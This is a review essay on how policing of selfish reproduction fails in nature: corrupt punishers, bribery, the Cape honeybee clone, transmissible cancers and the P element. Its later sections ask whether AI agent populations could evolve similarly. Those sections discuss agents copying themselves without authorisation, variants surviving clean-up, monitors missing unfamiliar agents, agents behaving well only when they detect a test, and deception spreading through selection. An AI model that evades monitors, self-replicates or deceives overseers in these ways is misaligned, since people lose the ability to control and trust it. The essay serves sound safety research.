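Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán argued from results like this that punishers in human societies should always face lighter punishment than others. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin object that real corruption goes with more crime, less trust and slower economic development. These correlations between societies do not show that corruption is the cause, but they are the opposite of what the original model predicts. The model also does not explain the Japanese ant *Diacamma*, in which workers with inactive ovaries attack those with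 developed ones.

Their revision transfers a small payoff, 0.01 in the simulations, from cooperators that do not punish to any punisher they meet. In humans, this could represent the respect people give to someone who confronts a wrongdoer. When nobody defects, punishers lose nothing by punishing, so the transfer gives honest punishers a slight advantage over cooperators that leave punishment to others. A population of honest punishers is stable if both fines exceed 2, the extra payoff an individual gets by defecting against a cooperator.

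Fines of 4 and 2.5 meet this condition too. The same rules can therefore support either a corrupt population with an average payoff below 0.4 or an honest one with a payoff of 2, depending on where the population starts. Simulations that began with nearly all cooperators never reached honest punishment. Up to 80% of those that began with nearly all corrupt punishers did, most often when the fines were heavy and about equal for everyone. Honest punishment then lasted as long as both fines stayed above 2. But when nobody defects, cooperators that make no payment can slowly spread by chance, and honest punishment may then be lost.

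In these models, punishers differ from others only in the fine they pay. *Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar and colleagues, 2018) models individuals who also differ in power, where powerful ones can punish more easily and more often escape punishment. When differences in power were large, a powerful and selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic and could exploit them. When power was more equal, most members shared the work of punishment. Punishment maintained a high level of altruism in both cases, so the group gained either way.

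These models are mainly about human societies, although both papers compare their results with insects. The closest natural examples are species such as the tree wasp, in which the queen and egg-laying workers seem to do nearly all the punishing. Such cases show that corrupt police exist, but not whether a group with honest police would do better.

### When a central authority takes bribes

Humans often pay a central authority to punish for them. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) models what happens if members can bribe that authority. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, can pay into a shared fund that triples and is then divided equally. Some members punish free-riders themselves. Others pay a fee to the authority, which fines everyone who does not pay the fee, including those who punish free-riders directly. Corrupt members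 contribute nothing to the fund and avoid the authority's fines by paying it a bribe, worth half the fee in the simulations.

With a weak authority, about 93% of the population end up punishing free-riders themselves, and 95% contribute to the fund. With a strong authority, only 49% contribute. About 35% of the population pay the authority to punish, 19% bribe it and 20% refuse to take part in the fund at all. The strong authority drives out the members who would have punished the corrupt ones directly, so nothing restrains corrupt members once bribery makes the authority's punishment ineffective.

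Abdallah and colleagues conclude that a weaker authority works better when bribery is possible, but this is true only if the authority punishes its competitors. When they added members who both pay the fee and punish free-riders themselves, those members made up 96% of the population under a strong authority, and cooperation stayed high. The main danger in the model is therefore an authority that eliminates other police, and its strength matters because it makes this possible. We can also learn little about corrupt officials from the model, since its authority is a set of rules with no interests of its own.

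### When the weaker partner can only stop cooperating

Members of a group can also restrain one another without police, by refusing to help those who do not help them. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, examined whether this works between unequal partners. In their model, which they developed mainly for humans, two partners meet, and each can help the other at a loss of *c* to itself. The stronger partner's help is worth (1 + *α*)*b* and the weaker partner's is worth (1 − *α*)*b*, so a larger *α* increases inequality without changing the total benefit. After each meeting, they meet again with probability *w*. Each partner either never helps, or helps at first and then copies what the other did last time.

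Consider a strong partner that meets a weak one willing to reciprocate. If the strong partner never helps, it receives (1 − *α*)*b* once, and then the weak partner stops. If it helps, it gains (1 − *α*)*b* − *c* at every meeting, and there are 1/(1 − *w*) meetings on average. Helping is the better choice if

$$w > \frac{c}{(1-\alpha)b}$$

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4, equal partners can sustain cooperation when the chance of meeting again is above 40%. When *α* is 0.5, the chance must be above 80%. When *α* is 0.6 or more, cooperation cannot last however often they meet, because the stronger partner gains no more from the weaker partner's help than it gives up by helping in return.

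Inequality also reduced cooperation in a second game, in which two partners share a task that is worth doing even alone, such as clearing a snowdrift from a road. When partners were not very likely to meet again, selection favoured individuals that cooperated with equal or stronger partners but exploited weaker ones. This strategy worked because a weak partner was still better off clearing the road alone than leaving it blocked.

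Colnaghi and colleagues cite several experiments with people that support the general result. In these, unequal payoffs reduced cooperation, and players with less to gain from cooperating were more tempted to defect. But they also cite research in which unequal power to punish increased cooperation. The difference may arise because the weaker partner in their model can only withdraw its help, which matters little to a partner that hardly needs it. The cichlid breeders and the bobtail squid, by contrast, are the stronger parties and impose the penalty themselves.

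## When has policing in nature broken down?

A selfish lineage can escape policing without being stronger than its police if they cannot recognise it, if the population it enters has never evolved a defence against it, or if it reproduces by a route that existing defences do not block. All three contributed to the most destructive known failure of policing in honeybees, which began when beekeepers moved hives.

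### The Cape honeybee clone

South Africa has two native subspecies of honeybee, the Cape honeybee near the southern coast and the savannah honeybee further north, with a belt of hybrids between them. A savannah worker's unfertilised eggs develop into males, as in other honeybees, but a Cape worker's usually develop into females, which biologists call thelytoky. Egg formation in the Cape worker halves the number of chromosomes as usual, but two of the resulting nuclei then fuse, which restores the full set. The daughters are almost exact genetic copies of their mother.

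*Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022) credits the discovery to George Onions, an amateur beekeeper who published his observations in 1912. Dark local workers had entered his colonies of Italian bees and laid eggs, even when a queen was alive. Their daughters laid eggs too, instead of foraging or building comb, and the colonies eventually collapsed.

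*Cape Honey Bee* (Allsopp) reports that beekeepers moved around 400 Cape colonies to the region around Pretoria in 1990. Two outbreaks in the 1980s had been small and easy to contain, but this time Cape workers spread widely through savannah colonies. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) reports that the invaders are the asexual offspring of a single worker. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) estimates that they took over about 30,000 colonies, while Mumoki and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate that beekeepers had lost 50,000 to 100,000. Both figures are rough, but even the lower one amounts to 75 colonies for every Cape colony moved.

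A takeover can begin when a bee flies home to the wrong hive by mistake. Neumann and Hepburn describe an experiment in which researchers marked 12,034 workers from Cape, savannah and hybrid colonies and looked for them ten days later. They found 579 in other hives at the same site and 89 at different sites, up to about a kilometre away. Cape workers were more likely than the others to reach a different site, though over 80% of those that did came from one colony. Guard bees at the hive entrance do not seem to be the weak point. In *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers*, Beekman, Wossler and Martin found that savannah guards admitted 15% of Cape strangers and 18% of strangers from their own subspecies.

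Once inside, a Cape worker tends to keep away from the queen, whose pheromones (chemical signals) would normally suppress the worker's ovaries. Host workers attack some intruders and feed others. In one test, about half the clone's workers survived in savannah colonies. The survivors develop ovaries and queen-like pheromones, and at first lay a single egg in each cell, as a queen does. Nurse bees then give the clone's larvae extra food. A host colony can raise 3,000 to 10,000 clone workers, which forage little, if at all. At some point the host queen disappears, and nobody knows whether the intruders kill her. The colony dies after about nine weeks on average, and some of the clone's workers move on to other hives.

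The infestation can spread quickly even if very few workers take over new colonies. If each dying colony produces two workers that each take over a new colony, and every takeover lasts nine weeks, the number of infested colonies doubles every nine weeks. A single infested colony then leads to the loss of 50,000 colonies in about two years and eight months.

### Why did the clone's eggs survive?

Pirk (2001), in *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, describes a test of how well savannah and Cape bees remove workers' eggs. Researchers moved 2,480 eggs into colonies with a queen and counted the survivors after 24 hours. The approximate survival rates were:

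| Colony receiving the eggs | Savannah workers' eggs | Cape workers' eggs | Queens' eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Cape | 1% | 10% | 20% |

Wenseleers and Ratnieks measure how effective policing is by comparing the survival of workers' and queens' eggs. By this measure, policing is only about 50% effective in the savannah colonies, compared with about 98% in European honeybees. Savannah bees removed their own workers' eggs no more thoroughly than Cape workers' eggs, so they seem to be lax about workers' eggs in general. However, the test used only two savannah colonies.

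The Cape eggs in this test came from ordinary Cape workers, not from the clone, whose eggs seem to survive better. Neumann and Hepburn report that savannah bees remove the clone's eggs less often than savannah workers' eggs. The removal rate for the clone's eggs is between the rates for eggs laid by Cape queens and by ordinary Cape workers. The reason is probably chemical. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* notes that Cape workers imitate several of a queen's secretions, including those of a gland that may help mark her eggs.

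The clone's workers also lay eggs where policing is weak. *Spatial differences in worker policing facilitate social parasitism of Cape honeybee workers* (Neumann, Pirk and Hepburn, 2003) describes an experiment that confined queens to the lower box of two-box hives. Near the queen, Cape and savannah bees both removed more workers' eggs than queens' eggs. In the upper box, savannah bees removed the two kinds at similar rates. In infested savannah colonies, the parasites' brood first appears far from the queen, on the outermost combs.

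### Do Cape bees police one another at home?

Relatedness does not favor policing among Cape workers. A worker's daughter is a copy of her mother, so the other workers are as closely related to her, on average, as to one of the queen's daughters. Policing can therefore evolve only if it makes the colony more productive. Pirk suggests that it does, because laying workers often put several eggs in one cell, where only one larva can survive. If this delayed each new bee by one day, the colony's maximum growth rate would fall by about 5%.

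Researchers disagree about whether Cape bees police. In 1999, Moritz and colleagues found through DNA tests that workers had produced some of the young in Cape colonies with a queen, and took this to mean that the bees didn't police. Pirk replies that a few eggs can survive even when bees destroy most of them. Delaplane (2018), in *Enigmatic Cape Bee*, writes that neither subspecies removes Cape workers' eggs, but in the test above Cape colonies removed about 90% of them. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, tested three Cape colonies and found that policing varied, and that one colony removed no workers' eggs. The three colonies seemed to differ in ancestry, so interbreeding with savannah bees may explain the variation.

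Part of the disagreement may come from looking at removal rates on their own. The colonies that destroyed 90% of workers' eggs also destroyed about 80% of queens' eggs, so their policing was only about 50% effective against Cape workers. Pirk also found that Cape bees removed fewer workers' eggs in wet or cold weather, so how strict a colony looked could change from week to week. Cape bees probably do police one another, but weakly and unevenly.

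Even where policing is weak, workers rarely reproduce while their colony has a queen, but do so more often when it loses her or prepares to swarm, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. A worker has most to gain at those times, because a daughter raised as a queen can found a colony. Allsopp reports that Cape workers lay in the cells where colonies rear queens, and that up to half of Cape queens are the daughters of workers.

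Yet Neumann and Hepburn know of no reports of laying workers making a Cape colony waste away, as savannah colonies do. They think the main difference is that savannah queens cannot suppress the ovaries of Cape workers. Cape workers can also clone themselves and imitate a queen in their home region, so these abilities alone do not explain the disaster, which followed the move north.

### What has become of the clone?

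Since 1993, South African law has restricted the movement of colonies across the boundary between the subspecies. Several attempts to eradicate the clone have failed. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* gives the clone's range as about 275,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than the United Kingdom. Estimates of the continuing damage vary. Allsopp (2020) puts it at 50,000 colonies a year, and Live Science's *Single bee is making an immortal clone army* attributes the collapse of 10% of savannah colonies each year to the clone. A survey covering 2009 to 2011 found that South African beekeepers lost about 41% of their colonies annually from all causes.

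The clone's survival is surprising because asexual reproduction of this kind should quickly use up its genetic diversity. When chromosomes exchange parts before two nuclei fuse, each generation loses about a third of its diversity on average. Live Science describes how Oldroyd and colleagues prevented a Cape queen from mating and compared her asexual offspring with those of four workers. The chromosomes of the queen's offspring had exchanged parts about 100 times as often as those of the workers' offspring. Because workers mostly avoid this exchange, they can keep producing near-perfect copies of themselves.

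Beekeeping probably helps the clone persist. Commercial beekeepers who move their hives have suffered more than hobbyists who keep theirs in one place, and opening a hive or swapping combs lets parasites get past the guards. Most honeybees in South Africa are wild, and a mathematical model that Neumann and Hepburn cite suggests that wild savannah bees could coexist with the clone even though infestations would tend to destroy whole apiaries. Savannah colonies also have some resistance, and remove parasites faster after a first encounter with them.

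### Anarchistic honeybees

Honeybees can also fail to recognise eggs laid by workers of their own subspecies. In very rare colonies, which biologists call anarchistic, most of the males are workers' sons even though the queen is present. The mothers usually belong to only a few of the colony's groups of full sisters, so the tendency to lay eggs must be partly inherited.

Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, tested whether anarchistic workers lay eggs that other bees find more acceptable. They put eggs from anarchistic workers, ordinary workers and queens into both normal and anarchistic colonies. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs lasted more than two hours. Anarchistic workers' eggs survived much better, and in some trials as well as queens' eggs. Anarchistic colonies also discriminated less against workers' eggs of either kind. Policing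 therefore fails both because anarchistic workers' eggs are harder to detect and because bees in anarchistic colonies police less carefully.

The disguise seems to resemble that of Cape workers, with more queen pheromones and high levels of queen-like chemicals that may coat the eggs. But it may have a drawback. In the common wasp, the same hormone seems to control both fertility and the signals that mark a queen's eggs. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* points out that a wasp laying queen-like eggs might also smell fertile herself, which would alert other workers that she is laying.

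Researchers in Sydney bred a line of anarchistic bees in which up to 41% of two-week-old workers had active ovaries. Workers from such a line do slightly less work than normal bees, which helps to explain why their colonies do less well and why anarchy stays rare. Anarchistic workers produce sons, so their genes reach other colonies only when those sons mate. If the colony is too weak to raise many males, the trait spreads less. The Cape clone largely escapes this limit because its workers can leave a dying colony and reproduce in another.

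### Cancers that outlive the body they came from

A tumour normally dies with its host, just as an anarchistic worker loses out when her colony fails. A few cancers have outlived their hosts by spreading to other animals as living cells.

People first noticed large facial tumours on Tasmanian devils in 1996. Devils often bite one another's faces, and the bites transfer tumour cells. Pearse and Swift reported in 2006 that tumours from different devils had the same rearranged chromosomes. One devil had been born with an unusual chromosome that was missing from its tumour, so the tumour could not have grown from the devil's own cells. Later genetic work traced these tumours to a single female. In 2016, Pye and colleagues described a second contagious cancer that had started separately in a male.

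A devil's immune system should reject another animal's cells, as it would reject a skin graft. It normally recognises them by MHC molecules, which sit on the surface of cells and differ between individuals. Siddle and colleagues found in 2013 that cells of the first devil cancer display almost none of these molecules. The genes for the molecules are intact but inactive, and the researchers reactivated them in the laboratory with a signal that immune cells use. The cancer therefore survives partly because it goes unrecognised, as the Cape clone's eggs do.

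Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the number of devils fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020. It is unclear whether the epidemic is slowing. Patton and colleagues argued in 2020 that each infected devil had once infected about 3.5 others but by then infected only about one, which would mean the disease had stopped growing. Stammnitz and colleagues reanalysed the genetic data in 2024 and found no good evidence for this change.

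The equivalent cancer in dogs is much older and less deadly. It spreads mainly through mating, and every case descends from the cells of one dog. In 2019, Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared 546 tumours from around the world and estimated that this dog lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia. Dogs' immune systems often eventually shrink the tumours, and chemotherapy usually cures them.

Shellfish can catch cancer through seawater. In 2015, Metzger and colleagues showed that leukaemia-like cancers in soft-shell clams from distant parts of North America's east coast genetically matched one another rather than their hosts. The following year they reported contagious cancers in other shellfish, including one that had crossed between clam species.

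Germline sequestration does not stop cancers that spread from body to body without eggs or sperm. Their cells keep dividing in each new host, so adaptations that help them spread or hide can build up over thousands of years.

### A transposon that arrived before the defence

A transposon that enters the germline passes directly to the host's offspring, unlike a contagious tumour. The P element, a transposon, entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century. Laboratory strains founded from wild flies before about 1950 generally lack it, but by about 1980 it was in wild populations almost everywhere. In 1990, Daniels and colleagues found a P element in a distantly related fly, *Drosophila willistoni*, that differed from the *D. melanogaster* version in only one of 2,907 letters of DNA. Nobody knows how the element crossed between the species, although some researchers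 suspect that a mite that feeds on flies' eggs carried it.

The damage P elements do in flies depends on which parent carries them. When a male with P elements mates with a female that has none, the elements copy themselves freely in the offspring's germ cells, and many of the offspring are sterile. The reverse cross does little harm, because a mother with P elements usually supplies her eggs with small RNA molecules that silence the elements. Flies without P elements therefore already have machinery that can silence them, but lack the matching RNA to guide it.

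Flies can acquire that RNA when a P element happens to insert itself into one of the regions of DNA that produce silencing molecules. These regions make up roughly 3% of the genome. If insertions landed at random, the chance that at least one of *n* new copies fell into such a region would be

$$1 - (1-0.03)^n$$

which is 50% after 23 insertions and 95% after about 100. The faster the transposon copies itself, the sooner it is likely to trigger its own silencing. A suppressor of a meiotic driver has no such advantage, because it must wait for a suitable mutation that the driver does nothing to produce.

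Silencing can begin quickly. Khurana and colleagues found in 2011 that females from the harmful cross were sterile when young but regained fertility as they aged and began to silence the P element. Their offspring could inherit the resistance. The element has also moved into a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, and Kofler and colleagues caught flies from a population in the early stages of this invasion. They reported in 2018 that in warm laboratory conditions the element spread for about 20 generations, then stopped spreading as the flies began making RNA against it. Wild American populations of *D. melanogaster* evolved silencing within decades.

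### Which failures are common, and which last?

The four failures differ in their main cause, in how often biologists have seen them and in whether the defence recovered:

| Failure | Main cause | Known frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchistic honeybees | Police do not recognise the eggs | Very few colonies | Remains rare, partly because the colonies do less well |
| Cape honeybee clone | A move into a population with no matching defence | One large invasion, several small outbreaks | Still killing colonies after 30 years |
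| Transmissible cancers | A new route of reproduction | About a dozen lineages | Severe in devils, usually treatable in dogs |
| P element | Defence arrives late | At least seven transposon invasions of this fly in 200 years | Silenced within decades |

Most of the cases have more than one cause. The clone also benefits from failed recognition and a new way to reproduce, but comparing it with other bees helps separate these causes. Anarchistic workers lay eggs that other bees accept, but they have not caused an epidemic. Ordinary Cape workers can also clone themselves, and the colonies around them survive. The epidemic came when workers that could do both reached hosts that could not control them, in a region where beekeepers kept moving hives.

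The longest-lasting failures involve lineages that can leave a host before it dies. The P element also reaches new hosts, but only when flies mate, so it depends on its carriers reproducing. Flies could control it quickly because they already had a general system for silencing transposons and needed only the right RNA. Savannah bees have no comparable way to acquire a sample of the clone's disguise and pass it on. Beekeepers who replace dead colonies with equally susceptible ones may also weaken selection for resistance.

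An AI agent could resemble a Cape worker in a savannah hive if it were moved into a system whose monitors were built for other agents, because those monitors might not recognise its behaviour. But the comparison holds only until someone notices that the monitors are failing. The people running the system could then change them within days, without waiting for resistance to evolve.

Disasters like the clone are rare. Cancer is widespread among animals, but biologists have found only about a dozen lineages that spread naturally from one animal to another. By comparison, brief failures may be fairly common, at least among transposons. In 2024, Scarpa, Kofler and colleagues examined DNA from museum flies and found that seven families of transposon had invaded *D. melanogaster* in the past 200 years. They suspect that human activity caused this high rate, perhaps by bringing together fly species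 that had lived apart.

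## Are AI agents the kind of population this biology describes?

Natural selection produced both the honeybee's policing and the clone that evades it. If nothing similar acts on AI agents, we can learn little about them from some of this biology, even if a particular agent is selfish or cooperative. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* starts from the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance.

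### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

Inheritance requires some form of copying, which is easy to find among AI agents. A company copies a model whenever it starts another instance, and a coding agent may start copies of itself to divide up a large task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to copy themselves to other computers, and the best succeeded in about a third of runs. This shows that models can copy themselves, but not that they would try unprompted. Selection may not require copying, since *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce.

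AI agents also inherit variation. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose copies inherit its instructions and working notes, can revise them, and pass the revisions on to their own copies. Developers add more variation when they retrain a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or merge the weights of two models.

The condition about success is harder to judge. The biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), argues that AI already meets all the conditions, because people are more likely to reuse, refine or deploy the variants that perform well. He counts a developer's choice of model as selection, which Lewontin's definition allows. Cadotte sets a higher standard for showing that a deployed population is evolving on its own. Researchers would need evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave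 descendants, and nobody seems to have produced it.

That evidence would matter because selection can make a population more dangerous without changing any agent in it. Suppose 1% of the copies made by most agents are unauthorised, but the rate is 5% for a variant that makes up a tenth of the population. If the variant leaves 20% more descendants per generation than the other agents, it will make up about half the population after 12 generations. The average rate will have risen from 1.4% to 3%, although tests of individual agents would find nothing new.

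*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking each system for five properties: whether it can start new instances; whether changes to things like its prompts, memory or code persist; whether it can produce variants; whether anything favours some variants over others; and whether it can reach the outside world through tools such as web browsers or cloud computing. This is more useful than asking whether "AI" evolves, because a chatbot that forgets each conversation lacks several of these properties, while an agent that edits its own tools and rents its own servers could have all five.

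### Breeders and ecosystems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces would select among AI agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will generally achieve more. Firms that use law-abiding agents then lose to firms that don't, and the less scrupulous design spreads even if some developers build altruistic agents. Hendrycks also points out that how far a population evolves depends on the number of generations, and AI generations might eventually take minutes.

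In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and the variants that become common are those that persist and spread.

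Evolutionary methods in AI development mostly resemble breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests that version on programming problems and lets successful versions become parents. The standard example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without an assigned goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. It also describes how hosts evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators.

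Tierra's programs were far too simple to plan any of this, which is one reason the three researchers fear an ecosystem of much more capable agents. Another reason is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary rogue copies but only 90% of a resistant variant, and the survivors then multiply equally fast. Each round makes the variant ten times as common relative to the ordinary copies, so a variant that began as one copy in a million makes up about half the population after six rounds.

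They do not consider breeding safe either, though they think it less likely to end in catastrophe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that did not help the animals escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. AI need not surpass human intelligence to do so, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

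### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks by separating two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction, including dog breeding. The prediction of selfishness, however, is based on blind selection. A dog that bites people is likely to leave fewer puppies, because people control which dogs breed. By this standard, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and becomes feral if they lose that control. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs are, but the danger then reflects what the breeders wanted.

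Maarten Boudry applied this argument to the new paper in a reply published in the same journal in July 2026 and shortened from an essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, human benchmarks largely determine which agents become parents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected that nobody has central control over models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Boudry answers that thousands of users with different preferences act as breeders, much as people did when they created dog breeds. He argues that such varied selection makes it less likely that all lineages will converge on one selfish type. Some users will choose models for their ability to evade filters or attack computers, but he attributes any resulting harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

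Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire for power, noting that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. Deception does not currently help a model's lineage, because developers retrain models that deceive. *What Does AI Want?* adds that deceptive markings on a moth's wings help spread its genes, whereas deceiving a user has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

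Boudry concedes that AI systems may well go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them, and that they would be hard to eradicate. But he thinks the likely result would be a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception, whether evolved or trained, gives a system leverage over people that could help it gain the ability to reproduce. They note that models have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution," but say it makes an ecosystem possible. Since the worst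 outcome could be the collapse of society, they want regulation before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked without understanding their animals' inner workings, and that precaution has caused harm too, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine.

Boudry has the better case about the present. People still make most of the decisions about which AI systems to copy, and the three researchers do not claim that feral evolution has begun. Boudry's reassurances about the future are weaker. A chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays, while an agent may have passwords and be able to run code. An agent might also be able to study the criteria people use to select it, which a dog can't do. Computer viruses have had little ability to redesign themselves, so we can learn little from decades of containing them about how to contain programs that have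 that ability.

Domestication also may not guarantee honest AI, even where people fully control copying. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If people reward both real usefulness and the appearance of it, both evolve. Suppose an honest model scores 10 for useful work, while a deceptive one scores 8 for useful work and 3 for work that only looks useful. If people allocate computing power by total score, the deceptive lineage's size relative to the honest one grows by 10% each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, it is in the majority after 49 generations. Developers do select against deception, as Boudry argues, but they can do so only when they detect it.

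Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This helps only if the tasks measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare natural selection with two faster processes: inheritance of what individuals learn, and "agent-directed" evolution, in which agents also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. Individuals in their model choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and those that chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses it, the lineage grows fastest when *f* = *p*. Otherwise, the logarithmic growth it loses per generation is

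$$R = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.8 but a faulty evaluation rewards agents for moving *f* towards 0.6. At 0.6, *R* is about 0.09, so the lineage grows roughly 9% less per generation than it could. Testing more variants only gets the agents to the wrong value sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes, not the evaluator's score. In this model the danger comes from directed search, so ruling out Darwinian evolution would not remove it.

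Experience with animals and plants also suggests that domestication can fail. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral species, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have returned to it. AI agents have a similar handicap because they still depend on people for chips and electricity. This gives people power over them as long as the agents cannot get these things another way.

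### Are copies of one model relatives?

Relatedness among animals concerns the gene that controls the behaviour in question. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, memory, tools and owner as well as its weights. Two instances of one model therefore do not necessarily have a relatedness of 1, as clones do, even though their weights are identical. In Frank's model, a group of clones would restrain itself and need no police, but identical weights alone do not show that a group of agents would restrain itself too.

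Suppose a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate a contract. The seller would save €150 if the buyer accepted a later delivery date, which would cost the buyer €100. Hamilton's rule with *r* = 1 predicts that the buyer's agent will agree without asking for anything in return, but an agent that follows its instructions will demand at least €100 off the price. Conversely, models from rival developers may have no conflict if they work for one owner on the same project.

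Kin selection also works only if help leads to more copies of the helper's genes. When one instance of a model helps another, people do not normally make more copies of the model as a result. Instances might still favour one another because of their training, or because they reason that they are in some sense the same agent. But how strongly they did so would not follow from the proportion of weights they share, and developers could train them to behave differently.

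A better measure for AI agents is how far their goals overlap, which designers can influence. Rewarding every agent for the group's result creates some of the shared interest that cells get from descending from one egg. But if designers rank the agents against one another and keep only the best, even perfect copies have a reason to cheat. Identical weights still matter for enforcement, because two copies are likely to have similar blind spots. A monitor may be bad at catching a copy of itself, even if it isn't trying to protect it.

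It is also not always clear what counts as an individual. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that one AI system may consist of dozens of models, each started for a brief task, with no lasting entity behind them. An instance that will shut down in ten minutes may have little to lose from punishment unless the consequences reach its successors or its owner.

### What else differs from biology?

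Worker bees acquiesce to policing without calculating their chances, but AI agents can reason about whether anyone is watching, and may behave well only when they think someone is. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent that understood how people were selecting it would try to hide its selfishness, but they object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection is sound against the claim that evolution will make AI selfish, but an agent could also acquire a selfish goal from training or from a malicious owner. We can conclude that few bees are trying to lay eggs when few do, but we can't draw the same conclusion about agents that rarely misbehave during a test, because they may have recognised the test.

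We can also infer less about an AI agent from its descent. An animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents, but a developer can merge the weights of separate models, and an agent can pick up a method from another agent's notes or messages. Brooks compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance from other species. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes lineages and makes natural selection less effective. Their argument offers some reassurance about slow, cumulative evolution, but borrowing also lets a harmful trait spread even if its carriers leave no descendants. For example, removing an agent and all its copies would not remove a harmful method it had already written into a shared file.

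AI lineages can also change faster than biological ones. Most mutations are small and random, whereas an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris shows that a lineage's long-run success then depends more on how well its members design successful descendants than on how well they perform themselves. Without further assumptions, performance need not improve at all. The main problem for enforcement is recognition, because a monitor that reliably identifies misbehaviour in one generation may fail to recognise it in the next.

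The last difference favours the enforcers, because designers can build controls before they are needed. Scott and West's suppressors could arise only through a suitable mutation, and savannah bees had no defence ready when the Cape clone arrived. Cadotte notes that developers can specify before deployment who may copy a model, what its successors inherit and which resources they may acquire, and can check these controls mathematically under stated assumptions. Designers can also use forms of enforcement that evolution would never have favoured, such as a monitor that gains nothing from the group's success. They still have to anticipate the problem, and Boudry doubts that anyone could predict exactly which feral agents would cause trouble.

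### Which biological results need natural selection?

Selection explains why worker bees evolved to control the food that larvae receive. It is not needed to explain why a starved larva fails to become a full-sized queen. This difference between how a mechanism arose and how it works helps to sort the biological results:

| Biological result | Does the effect depend on selection? | When it could apply to AI agents |
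|---|---|---|
| Close relatives restrain themselves | Yes | Training or owners give the agents shared goals |
| Workers stop laying eggs that others would eat | Yes | Agents learn from or foresee failure, and lose something by trying |
| Suppressors spread and stop a selfish gene | Yes | A defence that one agent finds can reach the others |
| Imperfect control leads to resistance | Yes | People or agents copy whatever escapes, or agents search for ways around the control |
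| Workers limit the number of queens through food | No | The enforcer controls something the agent cannot get elsewhere |
| Fights escalate when the strongest macaques are away | No | Other agents avoid challenging the enforcer |
| A strong partner stops returning a weak partner's help | No | The strong agent gains little from the weak one |
| Savannah bees fail to remove the clone's eggs | No | Monitors meet agents unlike those they were built for |

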